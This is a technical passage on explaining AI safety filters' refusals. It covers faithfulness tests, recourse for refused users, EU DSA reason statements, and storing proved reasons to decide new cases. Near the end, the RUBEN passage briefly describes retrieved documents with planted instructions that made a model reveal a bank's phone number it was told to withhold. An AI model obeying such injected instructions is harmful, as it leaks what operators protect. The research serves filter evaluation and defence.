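Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by rewarding a filter during training for using image tools only when they led to better-supported rationales. They report that the filter improved on strong alternatives by about 20%.

A rationale can be wrong about the picture and still be faithful, meaning that it gives the filter's actual reason. If a filter rejects an image because it mistakes an umbrella for a rifle, "the man is holding a rifle" is faithful even though it is false. Checking a rationale against the picture shows whether it is true, but finding out whether the filter relied on it takes other tests.

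### What removal tests measure

The most common tests of faithfulness remove part of the input and run the model again. ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, uses two of them. Let $R$ be the words that a rationale cites and $p$ the probability that the filter gives to its original verdict:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R \text{ alone})$$

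Removing the words that a good rationale cites should weaken the verdict (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words should preserve it (a sufficiency score near zero). The experiments on LEG and ARBITER removed the cited words but did not test them alone.

One can check the tests themselves on a filter whose real reasons are already known, such as the two toy filters from earlier sections. The first rejected the message "What dose of warfarin is lethal to a dog?" because it scored more than 4 points. The second rejected a contractor's email that broke both a credentials rule and a personal-data rule.

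| Cited features | Verdict without them | Verdict with only them | Really sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lethal" | Admit (3 points) | Admit (4 points) | No |
| "lethal" and "warfarin" | Admit (1 point) | Reject (6 points) | Yes |
| Credentials and external destination | Reject | Reject | Yes |

A removal test doesn't show whether a reason is sufficient for a rejection. "Lethal" passes the test because the filter admits the message without it, but the word alone isn't enough for a rejection. The credentials and the external destination are together a minimal sufficient reason to block the email, but they fail the test because the personal-data rule still blocks the email without them.

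Passing the test shows that $R$, the set of words whose removal reverses the verdict, shares at least one word with every minimal reason. This follows from the link between minimal and contrastive reasons. But $R$ may contain only one word from each minimal reason, as "lethal" does here, and may not include any complete reason.

Keeping only the cited words comes closer to testing sufficiency but, like masking, it can produce unnatural text and tries only one setting of the other features. Suppose the operator changes the toy filter to subtract 3 points for "vet". "Lethal" and "warfarin" still score 6 on their own, so the pair passes the sufficiency test, but a message that also contains "vet" scores 3 and gets through the filter.

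### Predicting other verdicts

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict what a model will do. The tester shows someone a verdict and its explanation, then asks them to predict the verdicts on related cases. The students who saw anchors did well on this kind of test. The test suits stored reasons because it covers cases other than the one the explanation came from.

It would expose the bad rationale for the warfarin message, because anyone who believed the toy filter looks for questions about poisoning dogs would wrongly expect it to reject the message about rat bait and a terrier.

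A test of whether a filter's explanation helps people predict its verdicts needs a baseline. Anyone who has read the policy can predict most verdicts of a filter that mostly follows it, so an explanation that only restates the policy could seem useful while adding nothing. The tester should also ask people to predict the same verdicts without the explanation, and ideally with one that another model wrote from the request alone. If people predict best with the filter's own explanation, it probably contains information about how that filter behaves. It could contain this information even if the filter wrote it after reaching its verdict.

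The experiments on LEG, ARBITER and LR-GUARD don't include this test. ARBITER's 85% agreement figure compares its reasoning with its verdict on the same request, so it doesn't measure how well the reasoning would predict the verdict on the next request.

### Checking whether the cited words suffice

Unlike the rationales described here, a minimal reason has been checked to be sufficient. Nobody has published such a check for these rationales, even by sampling. LEG's results suggest that many of its marks would fail. Islam and Surdeanu ran it on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as "how to kill a Python process?" The largest version trained on WildGuardMix wrongly rejected only 1.6% of the harmless prompts, which means that a word like "kill" seldom forces a rejection by itself. When LEG rejects "How to kill someone?" and marks only "kill",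 the mark leaves out something the verdict depends on. The human expert's longer phrase, "kill someone", would come closer to a sufficient reason.

The version trained on AEGIS2.0 rejected 22% of the same harmless prompts. So the same marked word can be much closer to a sufficient reason in one filter than in another, and the mark doesn't show which filter that is.

Training could address this directly. LEG's training rewards agreement with GPT-4o-mini's marks. It could also penalize insufficient sets, as Bassan and colleagues did on film reviews, though the marks would probably get longer.

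An operator can also check a rationale without retraining anything, by placing the marked words in 59 new messages of the kind the filter normally receives and seeing whether it rejects them all. The largest version of LEG takes about 15 milliseconds per message, so running all 59 would take less than a second, although writing realistic messages would take longer. If the filter admits several of them, she can add words from the original request to the rationale and test the longer set on new messages.

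## Does a true reason tell a refused user what to change?

Suppose the contractor whose email broke two rules is told that the filter rejected it for sending a password to an external address. That is a true and minimal reason for the verdict. He deletes the password and tries again, but the filter rejects the email again because it still contains the customers' addresses, which he isn't authorised to share.

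People applying for public housing in the US can run into the same problem. In an example from Arunkumar, a family has more than $100,000 in net assets and also owns a home it could live in. Under Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) rules, either fact alone disqualifies the family. Gemma-4-12B, a small language model, explained the denial by citing the assets and the correct regulation. If the family reduced its assets below the limit and reapplied, the home would still disqualify it.

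### The condition for recourse

Recourse is the ability to get a better decision by changing something. According to *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), a person has recourse if she can understand the decision and act on it.

Some changes would defeat the purpose of the request. If the contractor wants to send the customer list to someone outside the company, he can't change the destination or delete the addresses. Arunkumar calls such features the goal, $G$. Removing them from each minimal reason leaves the parts the user could still change. Here $\{C, E\}$ becomes $\{C\}$, the password, and $\{P, U\}$ becomes $\{U\}$, the missing authorisation. Let $\mathcal{R}_G(x)$ be the collection of these reduced reasons, excluding any that contain a smaller one.

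Now let $\Delta$ be the features that an explanation cites, leaving out those in $G$. Some change to $\Delta$ reverses the rejection exactly when

$$\Delta \cap R \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } R \in \mathcal{R}_G(x)$$

This follows from the hitting-set relationship between minimal and contrastive reasons, with the goal held fixed.

The explanation about the password has $\Delta = \{C\}$, which misses $\{U\}$. The contractor has to both delete the password and get authorisation. If nobody will authorise him, the goal and the missing authorisation force a rejection whatever else he does, so it is most useful to tell him that no change will help.

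One true reason is therefore enough only if it and every other reason share a feature the user can change. Arunkumar found a policy in which the user's goal alone determines whether they can change that feature. The policy restricts privileged containers, which are packages of software with extensive access to the machine they run on, but exempts updates to existing software. Changing the request to an update would resolve every rejection, but that doesn't help someone who wants to install something new.

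### Seven rule systems

Arunkumar tested how often one reason is enough by turning seven policies into small programs and checking every possible combination of their features. Two are example policies in Cedar, the AWS policy language, and two come from Gatekeeper, which checks requests to run software on a cluster of computers. The other three are US rules on food assistance, student aid and public housing.

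| Rule system | Denials with two or more reasons | Share of these in which no single reason gives recourse |
|---|---|---|
| Document sharing (Cedar) | 1,900 of 4,504 | 95% |
| Code hosting (Cedar) | 16 of 336 | 0% |
| Approved software sources (Gatekeeper) | 192 of 448 | 100% |
| Privileged containers (Gatekeeper) | 56 of 276 | 100% |
| Food assistance (SNAP) | 2,176 of 3,108 | 95% |
| Student aid (Title IV) | 3,246 of 3,428 | 99.8% |
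| Public housing (HUD) | 2,204 of 2,292 | 100% |

The code-hosting policy is the exception because all its reasons include the user's role, so changing the role addresses all of them.

These figures count each combination once, however rare it is in practice, so they aren't the rates that real applicants face. They also include denials that would stand whatever the applicant did, because of facts such as citizenship or certain past convictions. These make up between 45% and 86% of the denials with several reasons in the three benefit systems.

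### What language models tell the refused person

Arunkumar then had 20 language models explain a sample of 420 denials, half of which had several reasons. The larger models explained only the denials with several reasons. Each model received the request, the decision and, in most runs, the policy. The models answered each prompt five times, producing 141,750 explanations in total. Another language model listed the facts each explanation gave as reasons, and a program calculated whether changing those facts could reverse the decision.

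The default prompt called for two to four sentences for an audit log. On the denials with several reasons, the five Anthropic and OpenAI models, which Arunkumar calls the frontier group, gave recourse in 92% to 99% of cases. The rate was 44% to 97% for open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, and 23% to 70% for those with 8 to 21 billion. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the rates of four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%.

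The averages conceal a steep decline as the reasons multiply:

| Reasons, with the goal fixed | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Four open models with reasoning on | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

When a refusal has four or more reasons, the smallest change that would overturn it involves 4.5 facts on average. US guidance on credit denials advises lenders that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Arunkumar points out that a notice that follows this advice can still leave the applicant with no recourse.

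The best open model, Gemma-4-31B, also did much worse without the policy text. Its success rate fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. Similarly, a chatbot asked to explain a separate safety filter's refusal may often lack access to the filter's rules.

### Checking for correctness misses the problem

Most methods of grading an explanation test whether it is true or faithful. Arunkumar used AUROC to measure how well such checks pick out the explanations that give recourse. AUROC is the probability that a check rates a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

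A check of whether the explanation cited a reason from the policy's own record scored 0.93 for small models on denials with a single reason, and 0.49 across all 20 models on denials with several. Of 17,859 explanations that contained at least one complete, correct reason, 37% would still have left the person denied.

Language models acting as judges were also poor at telling whether the reasons were correct. Three judges rated between 84% and 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings had an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.62. On whether changing exactly the cited facts would get the request allowed, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. An operator who wants to rely on a judge would need some cases with known answers to check whether it is accurate.

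### Asking for every rule

Adding one sentence to the prompt, asking for every rule or missing permission behind the denial, helped all 14 open models that had started below 90%, with gains of 14 to 61 percentage points. The frontier models had little room to improve and gained at most 5 points. The explanations also became longer and often less precise. Small models cited an average of 4.6 facts, up from 3.3, and in ten of the eleven, a larger share of those facts was irrelevant to the denial.

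When Arunkumar asked three small models what the person should change, the success rate moved by between −6 and +2 points. Giving the same models a computed list of all the reasons worked much better, raising the average success rate to 95%. An operator with a rule gate can compute that list, and could also show it to the user without using a language model.

### How far to trust the numbers

The study is a single-author preprint. Its simplified rule systems each reduce a policy to between 5 and 10 features, and the food-assistance rules cover only one-person households. The percentages also depend on a language model reading the explanations correctly. The author labelled 200 explanations by hand and agreed with the model's verdict on recourse for 95% of them.

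The measure is an upper bound on how often the advice would work. An explanation passes if *some* change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, even if it suggests a different change. An explanation that cites every changeable fact would therefore pass whenever any change could help. When Arunkumar applied the changes that three small models proposed, the request got through in only 17% to 21% of cases, although 25% to 34% had passed the measure.

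The test also used language models in place of human readers. When given one true reason, the models chose facts that dealt with every reason in at most 4% of trials. When given all the reasons, they did so in 11% to 96% of trials, depending on the model. Real applicants might do better or worse.

### When the filter has no list of rules

A learned classifier has no list of rules from which to compute every reason for a refusal, so nobody can calculate in advance whether an explanation covers them all. But it is easy to test a proposed change by editing the message and running the filter again. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same input, one successful run shows that the change works, and recourse requires only one such change. A failed run rules out only the change that was tested.

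A true reason can mislead here too, depending on how far the message is above the threshold. Consider again a filter that rejects any message with at least 9 of 16 warning signs. If a message has all 16, a minimal reason cites nine of them. Removing those leaves seven, and the filter admits the message. Now suppose that five signs are enough for a rejection. A minimal reason cites five, and removing them leaves eleven, which is still far too many. In general, if $k$ signs are enough and the message has $m$, removing the signs in one reason works only when

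$$m - k < k, \quad \text{or} \quad m < 2k$$

So one reason tells the user enough to fix a borderline message, but not a message with many more signs than the filter requires. Large classifiers don't just count signs, but the same problem can arise whenever each of several parts of a message could cause a rejection on its own.

Research on recourse for people affected by learned models has mostly studied decisions such as loans. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, warn that describing an input that would have succeeded doesn't tell people how to achieve it. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) proposes giving people a direction, then a new one based on where they are after making a change. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) notes that many existing methods either worked only for linear or differentiable models or needed causal information that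 is rarely available.

Sometimes the user shouldn't have to change anything. The policy in the rat-bait example allowed the woman's question, so the filter made a mistake and she needs a way to contest it. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) lists contesting a decision as a separate purpose of such explanations, alongside understanding it and learning what to change. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025) examined the policies of 14 online tools for generating content and found that they usually gave few specifics on how to appeal.

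### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services, which store material for their users, to explain restrictions on users' content or accounts. As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises Article 17, each "statement of reasons" must give:

- the restriction, with its territorial scope and duration where relevant
- the facts and circumstances the service relied on
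- whether it used automated means
- the legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it
- the user's options for redress

The list doesn't include what the user would have to change. A service could apparently meet these requirements by giving one true reason, even if a second reason would have led to the same restriction.

Online platforms, the hosting services that make users' material public, must also send their statements to a public database run by the European Commission. Each entry has up to 35 fields, including a compulsory category chosen from 17 (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026, *Towards More Granular Reasoning*). The database omits the restricted content to protect privacy, so outsiders can't check whether the stated reason fits the content. Anyone can search the free-text explanations and download the data (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

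The evidence suggests that these statements are not very informative. Ranucci and colleagues cite an estimate that over 99.8% of them rely on the provider's own terms instead of a law. Earlier studies they review found that platforms mostly left the optional fields empty, the free text was often formulaic, and nearly half of the platforms examined gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category. *Automated Transparency* (2024) attributes part of the problem to the database's structure, which gives platforms a lot of discretion.

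The categories overlap. "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" includes age restrictions and prohibited goods, which also have their own categories. Ranucci and colleagues note that a provider can choose between two true descriptions, and that no rule determines which to use.

### Does the duty cover a chatbot's output?

Article 17 probably doesn't cover a blocked answer, because it applies to restrictions on "information provided by the recipient of the service" (as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*), and the model produces the answer. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) accept in *Between search and platform* that a model's outputs fall outside the definition of hosting, but argue that it covers stored prompts and custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users configure and can share. Even if they are right about prompts, declining to answer one may not count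 as restricting it.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The extra duties this brings apply by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. They concern risks across the whole service, such as effects on minors and elections, and don't include explaining individual refusals. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider it an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. It is therefore unclear when, if ever, a filter's refusal in a chat will need a statement of reasons.

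Custom GPTs are a clearer case. If OpenAI blocks one from distribution, the builder can appeal or edit it to remove the problem, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Editing is practical only if the builder knows everything that must be removed. On enforcement in general, OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says only that the company "may notify" users of its reasons.

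### How much to disclose

A full list of reasons lets honest users fix every problem at once instead of discovering them one by one. It also helps auditors, because a single acceptable reason can hide an unacceptable one, as it did for the student from a rich hometown. But a fuller list also reveals more about where a filter's boundary lies, which can help people who want to get past it.

For decisions on benefits, Arunkumar recommends naming every reason, or at least saying that more than one applies, because each failed application takes the applicant time and money. The second option could also suit a safety filter whose operator doesn't want to publish the details. The contractor would then know that deleting the password might not be enough, and he could ask someone before trying again. The operator could still give auditors the full list of reasons in confidence.

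## Can a stored reason decide new cases for the same filter?

By definition, a proved sufficient reason decides every case it covers. As long as the filter and the features stay the same, an operator can store the reason and apply its verdict to any new case it covers without running the filter.

For the message filter with four yes-or-no features, six stored reasons decide all 16 possible combinations of features. Two of them, $\{C, E\}$ and $\{P, U\}$, settle the 7 rejections, and the other four settle the 9 admissions. The operator can start with fewer than six. When a message matches no stored reason, she runs the filter, computes a reason for its verdict and adds that reason to the store. An incomplete store of proved reasons never gives a wrong verdict, but she has to run the filter more often.

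Other filters need far more reasons. The filter that rejects any message with at least 9 of 16 warning signs only has to count them, but replacing it with stored reasons takes thousands. A message with exactly nine signs matches only one minimal reason, the one that lists those nine, so the store needs all 11,440 such reasons to cover every rejection. Covering every admission takes another 12,870, each listing eight absent signs. The total is 24,310 reasons for 65,536 possible messages.

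A partial store can still be useful if a few reasons cover most of the traffic. How often that happens depends on the filter. In experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, a typical anchor applied to few other cases, even though the classifiers worked on tables of personal data, which are much simpler than text.

### Making each reason cover more

A minimal reason fixes each of its features to a single value. Suppose a gate permits refunds only under $500 and rejects one of $700. The minimal reason is that the amount is $700, so it doesn't cover a refund of $701. In 2023 Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues proposed "inflated" explanations, which allow each feature a set of values. The method starts from a minimal reason and widens one feature at a time, checking that the reason still guarantees the verdict. For the refund, it would produce "$500 or more", which covers every refund rejected for its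 size. One inflated reason also covers the rule against sending credentials to either of two destinations with any of three tools, which took six ordinary reasons.

Another way to save space is to drop reasons that a broader one makes redundant. Suppose the company's software sets a "high risk" flag exactly when a message has at least nine of the 16 signs, and the filter rejects every flagged message. Among the messages that can occur, any nine signs guarantee a rejection, and so does the flag. The message with all 16 signs therefore has 11,441 minimal reasons, but the flag alone covers every case the others cover.

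Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, use an example of this form to argue for choosing reasons by coverage. They discard a reason $S$ if there is another sufficient reason $S'$ for the same verdict with

$$\text{cov}(S) \subset \text{cov}(S')$$

where $\text{cov}(S)$ is the set of possible cases that match $S$. Only the flag survives this test. Finding such reasons is computationally much harder than finding ordinary ones. Working from a sample of cases makes it far cheaper, but then reasons for opposite verdicts can conflict, as they did in the four-message log.

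### Why a reason about text is not a word rule

In a text filter, each feature is usually a position in the message. Suppose a filter rejects "How do I kill someone?" and a proposed reason fixes the fourth word as "kill" and the fifth as "someone". That reason doesn't cover "Please tell me how to kill someone", where the same words come sixth and seventh. To cover the phrase anywhere in messages of up to 100 words, the operator would need 99 such reasons, one for each position where the phrase could start.

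If we instead stored a rule that rejects any text containing "kill" and "someone", it would reject "Can someone tell me how to kill a computer process?", which a good filter admits. Requiring the two words to be next to each other fixes that mistake, but the rule would still reject "Did the butler kill someone in chapter two?" If the filter admits that question, then even the original reason was wrong, because "kill" and "someone" are the fourth and fifth words there too.

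The toy filter for poison questions doesn't have this problem. It adds the same points for "lethal" wherever the word appears, so its reasons are already word rules, built from features such as "contains 'lethal'". A language model's verdict, however, can depend on word order and the surrounding text. An operator who turns a reason tied to word positions into a word rule is making a new claim and needs to test it on realistic messages with the words in different places.

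Reasons to admit a message are even harder to reuse. If a reason leaves part of the message unspecified, someone could put a request for poison there. When a filter catches such requests anywhere in a message, a reason can guarantee admission only if it specifies nearly every word, so it will apply to little except repeats of the same message.

### When a lookup costs less than the filter

Reusing a stored reason can be faster than generating a new explanation. In the film-review experiments by Bassan and colleagues, Anchors took 22 seconds on average to explain one review, while comparing a message with a stored reason takes a tiny fraction of that. An operator who uses the store only for explanations still runs the filter on every case, so a bad reason can't cause a wrong verdict. If the filter's verdict contradicts a stored reason, she knows the reason is wrong.

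The larger saving comes from not running the filter at all. Let $c_F$ be the cost of running it, $c_L$ the cost of a lookup, and $h$ the hit rate, which is the share of cases that match a stored reason. With a store, the average case costs $c_L + (1-h)\,c_F$. This is less than $c_F$ exactly when

$$c_L < h\,c_F$$

Suppose a lookup takes 10 milliseconds because a small language model has to process each message before the program can search the store. The hit rate needed to break even depends on how slow the filter is:

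| Filter | Time per message | Hit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| LEG, which marks unsafe words | 15 ms | 67% |
| LR-GUARD, which hides its reasoning | 500 ms | 2% |
| ARBITER, which writes out two cases | 10,000 ms | 0.1% |

Cunningham and colleagues calibrated some of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. For those classifiers, a store that holds only reasons to reject could decide at most 0.1% of ordinary conversations, and may decide fewer. Nearly all the possible savings are in admissions, but part of a text can hardly ever guarantee that the filter will admit the whole text.

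Stored reasons can save time more easily in filters on agents' actions, because a program can read the fields of a tool call directly. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) rebuilt a system in which a language model reviews every action that would change a database. The reviews made simulated customer-service sessions 74% longer on average. Their own gate takes microseconds to apply fixed rules, which they compiled from a written policy rather than extracted from a filter. A program could check stored reasons about the same fields about as quickly. If a lookup takes 10 microseconds and the language model takes one second, the store saves time overall when it decides more than one case in 100,000.

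An alternative to a store is a small classifier like the one Na trained, which handles every case with about a hundredth of the computation of a filter that reasons first. A store would need a hit rate above 99% to save as much computation. The store's advantage is that proved reasons reproduce the original filter's verdicts exactly, while the small classifier adds errors of its own.

Reasons with estimated precision don't have that advantage. If a store has a hit rate of $h$ and its reasons have precision $p$ on current traffic, a share $h(1-p)$ of all cases get a different verdict from the filter's. With a hit rate of 30% and a precision of 95%, that is 1.5% of cases, or 15,000 a day for a service that handles a million messages a day.

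### Which reasons are worth keeping?

In the 1980s, researchers built programs that used explanation-based learning, which closely resembles computing a sufficient reason and storing it. After solving a problem, such a program proved why the solution worked, removed the details that the proof didn't need, and kept the rest as a general rule. The programs often became slower as they learned, because they had to compare every new problem with every rule.

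Steven Minton called this the utility problem. In a 1990 paper on PRODIGY, a planning program, he measured a rule's value as

$$\text{utility} = (\text{average saving} \times \text{frequency of use}) - \text{average cost of matching}$$

A rule with negative utility is better deleted, even if it is correct. If checking one stored reason takes a microsecond, a reason that saves ARBITER ten seconds per hit is worth keeping if it applies to at least one message in ten million. A reason that saves LEG 15 milliseconds per hit has to apply to at least one in 15,000. Only hits that no other stored reason covers should count. At that speed, checking all 24,310 reasons for the warning-sign filter one by one would take 24 milliseconds, longer than LEG takes to judge a message, though an index could reduce that.

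SAT solvers, the programs that can check whether a reason is sufficient, have a similar problem. Since Marques-Silva and Sakallah's GRASP (1996), many solvers have responded to a contradiction by identifying a set of choices that led to it and recording a "learned clause" that forbids that combination. A long run can produce millions of these clauses, and checking them all slows the search. Glucose, a solver from 2009, therefore periodically deletes about half of them, keeping those that a quality score predicts will be useful.

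A solver can safely delete learned clauses because each one follows from the original formula, so deleting one may slow the solver but can't change its answer. The same is true of proved reasons for a fixed filter, so an operator can start with a small store, keep the reasons that match most often and delete the rest without risking a wrong verdict.

### Do stored explanations improve a filter?

Most existing systems with a memory use it to make better decisions, and they still run a language model on each case. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system from Meta. Its library had 7,050 example requests, each labeled safe or unsafe and stored with an explanation of up to 50 words and an embedding of its text. For a new request, the system finds the two safe and two unsafe examples with the closest embeddings. A model with 8 billion parameters then takes the request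 and these examples as input and classifies the request as safe or unsafe.

The explanations are rationales for the labels. A larger model, Llama-3-70B, wrote them after the researchers told it each label, so they don't show what caused any of the filter's verdicts.

The researchers improved the filter without retraining it by adding examples to its library. They measured performance with AUPRC, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the filter ranks unsafe requests above safe ones. On I2P++, a dataset the filter hadn't trained on, AUPRC rose from 0.229 with the original library to 0.791 after they added 1,691 examples from I2P++ and one other dataset. Many of the new examples may have closely matched the test requests, because both came from the same datasets.

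None of these experiments compares the same library with and without its explanations. In a related test, Chen and colleagues swapped every label in the library and removed the explanations. The filter then rejected 99.5% of the safe requests, nearly all of which it had admitted before, so the examples and their labels could change a verdict without any explanation. But only 12.3% of the unsafe requests changed from "unsafe" to "safe". The researchers attribute this smaller effect to the underlying model's safety training.

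Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, did something similar for images. They stored a caption, label, rationale and policy for each past image. When the filter judged a new image, its prompt included the rationale and policy from the most similar past image. With GPT-4o as the filter, F1 was 0.726, compared with 0.584 when the prompt listed all 11 policies. The retrieved entry also shortened the prompt and supplied a policy that was probably relevant, so the rationale may not explain the gain. Retrieving the policy alone would help to separate these effects.

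*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system from the social network Xiaohongshu that stores a rationale with each past case for auditors to read, but doesn't use the rationales in its decisions. The system converts each post into a structured summary and compares it with a library of 40,000 past cases. Each of the 16 nearest cases votes for its own label only if its similarity to the new post reaches a threshold, which the researchers set for each case by testing on labelled posts. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human. On posts about conflict between men and women, precision was as high as 86.8% and recall (the share of posts in a category that the system finds) as high as 90.1%, depending on the category and policy.

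Each threshold effectively sets a boundary around a past case, and posts inside it get that case's label. This resembles the distance-restricted reasons described earlier, but the boundary is based on test results, not proof.

### Memories for agent filters

AGrail, a filter for AI agents, stores checks under a description of the agent's action and retrieves them when the agent attempts a similar one. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that moves a file and accidentally overwrites another. A useful check is whether a file with that name already exists at the destination. One language model revises the checks, and another carries them out or deletes those it classifies as wrong or redundant.

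The researchers tested the memory on Mind2Web-SC, a set of tasks in which web agents must follow safety rules. They compared a filter with no memory, one with a memory built beforehand and then frozen, and one that kept updating its memory during the test:

| Model and test cases | No memory | Frozen memory | Updated memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, familiar domains | 95.6 | 96.5 | 99.1 |
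| GPT-4o-mini, familiar domains | 67.9 | 70.9 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new domains | 89.7 | 93.9 | 94.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, new domains | 65.9 | 68.0 | 77.8 |

The frozen memory, the cleanest measure of reuse, added 0.9 to 4.2 points. In three of the four rows, most of the improvement came from letting the models keep revising the checks. The results for GPT-4o-mini varied a lot with the order of the test cases, so its smaller gains may not be reliable. Storing the checks doesn't save the filter's computation, because language models process them again for every action.

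Passing a stored check also isn't a sufficient reason to admit an action. For example, finding no file with the same name rules out only one danger.

Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, instead turn users' reports of mistakes into general policy statements, such as one that allows people in confidential jobs to share public information. The system counts how often later feedback supports each statement ($s$) and how often it contradicts it ($c$). It then estimates the chance $\theta$ that the statement will be right the next time it applies:

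$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(1+s,\ 1+c)$$

The Beta distribution describes which values of $\theta$ are plausible given the counts. LiSA takes a cautious value from the low end of this distribution and gives the statement to the language model only if that value passes a threshold. If LiSA uses the value that $\theta$ exceeds with 95% probability, a statement with one success and no failures scores 22%. With no failures, ten successes raise the score to 76%, and 58 successes raise it to 95%. That is almost the same as the 59 tests needed to claim 95% precision for a sampled reason.

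Any store of unproved reasons could use this rule. New reasons would start with little influence and gain more as evidence accumulated, and the filter would decide whenever no stored reason had enough support. But LiSA's counts measure agreement with users' corrections, which can be wrong, and the language model can still misapply a well-supported statement. Kim and colleagues note that the score doesn't guarantee correct decisions.

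Broad statements also fail near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable cases. When similar reports have different labels, LiSA writes narrower statements for each side. In the paper's experiments, these contributed most to the improvement.

### Reasons checked against every case

Some systems are small enough for a program to check a reason completely. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, a "shield" blocks actions that carry too high a risk. The shield is often a huge table that lists the permitted actions for every situation. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) explains such tables with decision trees.

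Rieder and colleagues build one decision tree in advance to sort situations by how dangerous they are. On request, the system computes a second tree, which explains the permitted actions for every situation in one branch of the first. In one example, a vehicle is 4 metres from an obstacle. The first tree classes the situation as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres, and the second permits only braking because the distance is less than 5 metres. Since the second tree covers the whole branch, the system could store it and reuse it. The trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shield.

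If a tree matches the table exactly, each path through it is a sufficient reason, though it may include unnecessary tests. Whether the shield's verdicts are safe depends on the model of the world that the researchers used to compute the table.

*RUBEN* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2026) applies an exhaustive check to a language model by using very coarse features. The tool explains answers that a model writes using retrieved documents, and each feature is whether a particular document is in the prompt. A set of documents counts as a rule only if the model gives the same kind of answer with that set and with every larger set that contains it. In one demonstration, two documents with planted instructions were together enough to make a weaker model reveal a bank's phone number, which it had been told not to do.

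Five documents allow only 32 combinations, so the tool can run the model on every combination and find a true minimal reason within those 32 cases, provided the model's answers don't vary between runs. The reason applies only to one question and one set of documents, so it doesn't help a later user with a different question. An operator could use the same method on a filter that reviews a message together with several files, to find which files force a rejection.

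The following table summarises what each system would offer someone looking for reusable reasons:

| System | Stored item | How the system finds it | Evidence that it fixes the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-RAG | Example, label and explanation | Similar text | None |
| Yang and colleagues' filter | Example, label, rationale and policy | Similar image | None |
| CaseLaw | Example and label; rationale for audit | Similar summary | Threshold tuned on labelled posts |
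| AGrail | Safety checks | Similar action | None |
| LiSA | Policy statement | Similar meaning | Counts of support and contradiction |
| Explained shield | Branch of a decision tree | Exact conditions | Can be checked against the full table |
| RUBEN | Set of documents | Not reused | Every larger set tested |

None of these systems computes minimal reasons from a language-model filter's own verdicts and uses them to decide later cases. No published study appears to have tested this on a deployed filter. An operator could test it without risk to users by computing reasons from one month's verdicts, applying them to the next month's traffic while the filter still made the decisions, and recording the hit rate and how often the resulting decisions matched the filter's.

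Yu and colleagues show why such a trial matters. They replayed their compiled rules over records of past agent sessions. One rule, applied to one tool, would have refused 95.9% of the calls in sessions where the agent had completed its task correctly, even though the rule had already passed their automatic checks for structural errors.

### What legal precedent adds

Courts have long used the reasons for past decisions to settle new cases. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) models this practice as a classifier. Each case is a set of factors, and each factor favours the plaintiff or the defendant.

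In their example, a plaintiff complains that the defendant misused a trade secret. The court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant obtained the secret by deception, even though the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. In a later case, another defendant uses deception, and the only factor in his favour is that the information was available elsewhere. The court must rule for the plaintiff again, since the same reason applies and the defence is weaker.

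More formally, let $X$ be the reason for the earlier decision and $O$ the opposing factors in that case. A later case with factors $s'$ and opposing factors $O'$ must have the same outcome if

$$X \subseteq s' \quad \text{and} \quad O' \subseteq O$$

If the product in the later case could be reverse-engineered, that is a new factor for the defendant, and the court may "distinguish" the precedent and rule the other way. A sufficient reason allows no such exception, because it guarantees the verdict whatever else is true. A precedent becomes a sufficient reason only if we add that every opposing factor missing from the first case is also missing from the later one.

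This works only if each factor always favours the same side. Liu and colleagues prove that a collection of precedents is consistent exactly when some classifier with this property agrees with all of them. The toy filter has this property, because each word always adds or always subtracts points. Since it rejected the message with "lethal", "warfarin", "dose" and "dog", it must also reject a message with the first three words and no "dog". An operator who knows which way each word counts can work this out from a single logged verdict, without computing a minimal reason.

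Language-model filters don't generally behave this way. The word "dose" might make one message about warfarin more suspicious but make another look like a routine question from a nurse. So a past rejection doesn't guarantee that the filter will reject a new message, even one that seems to contain more grounds for rejection.

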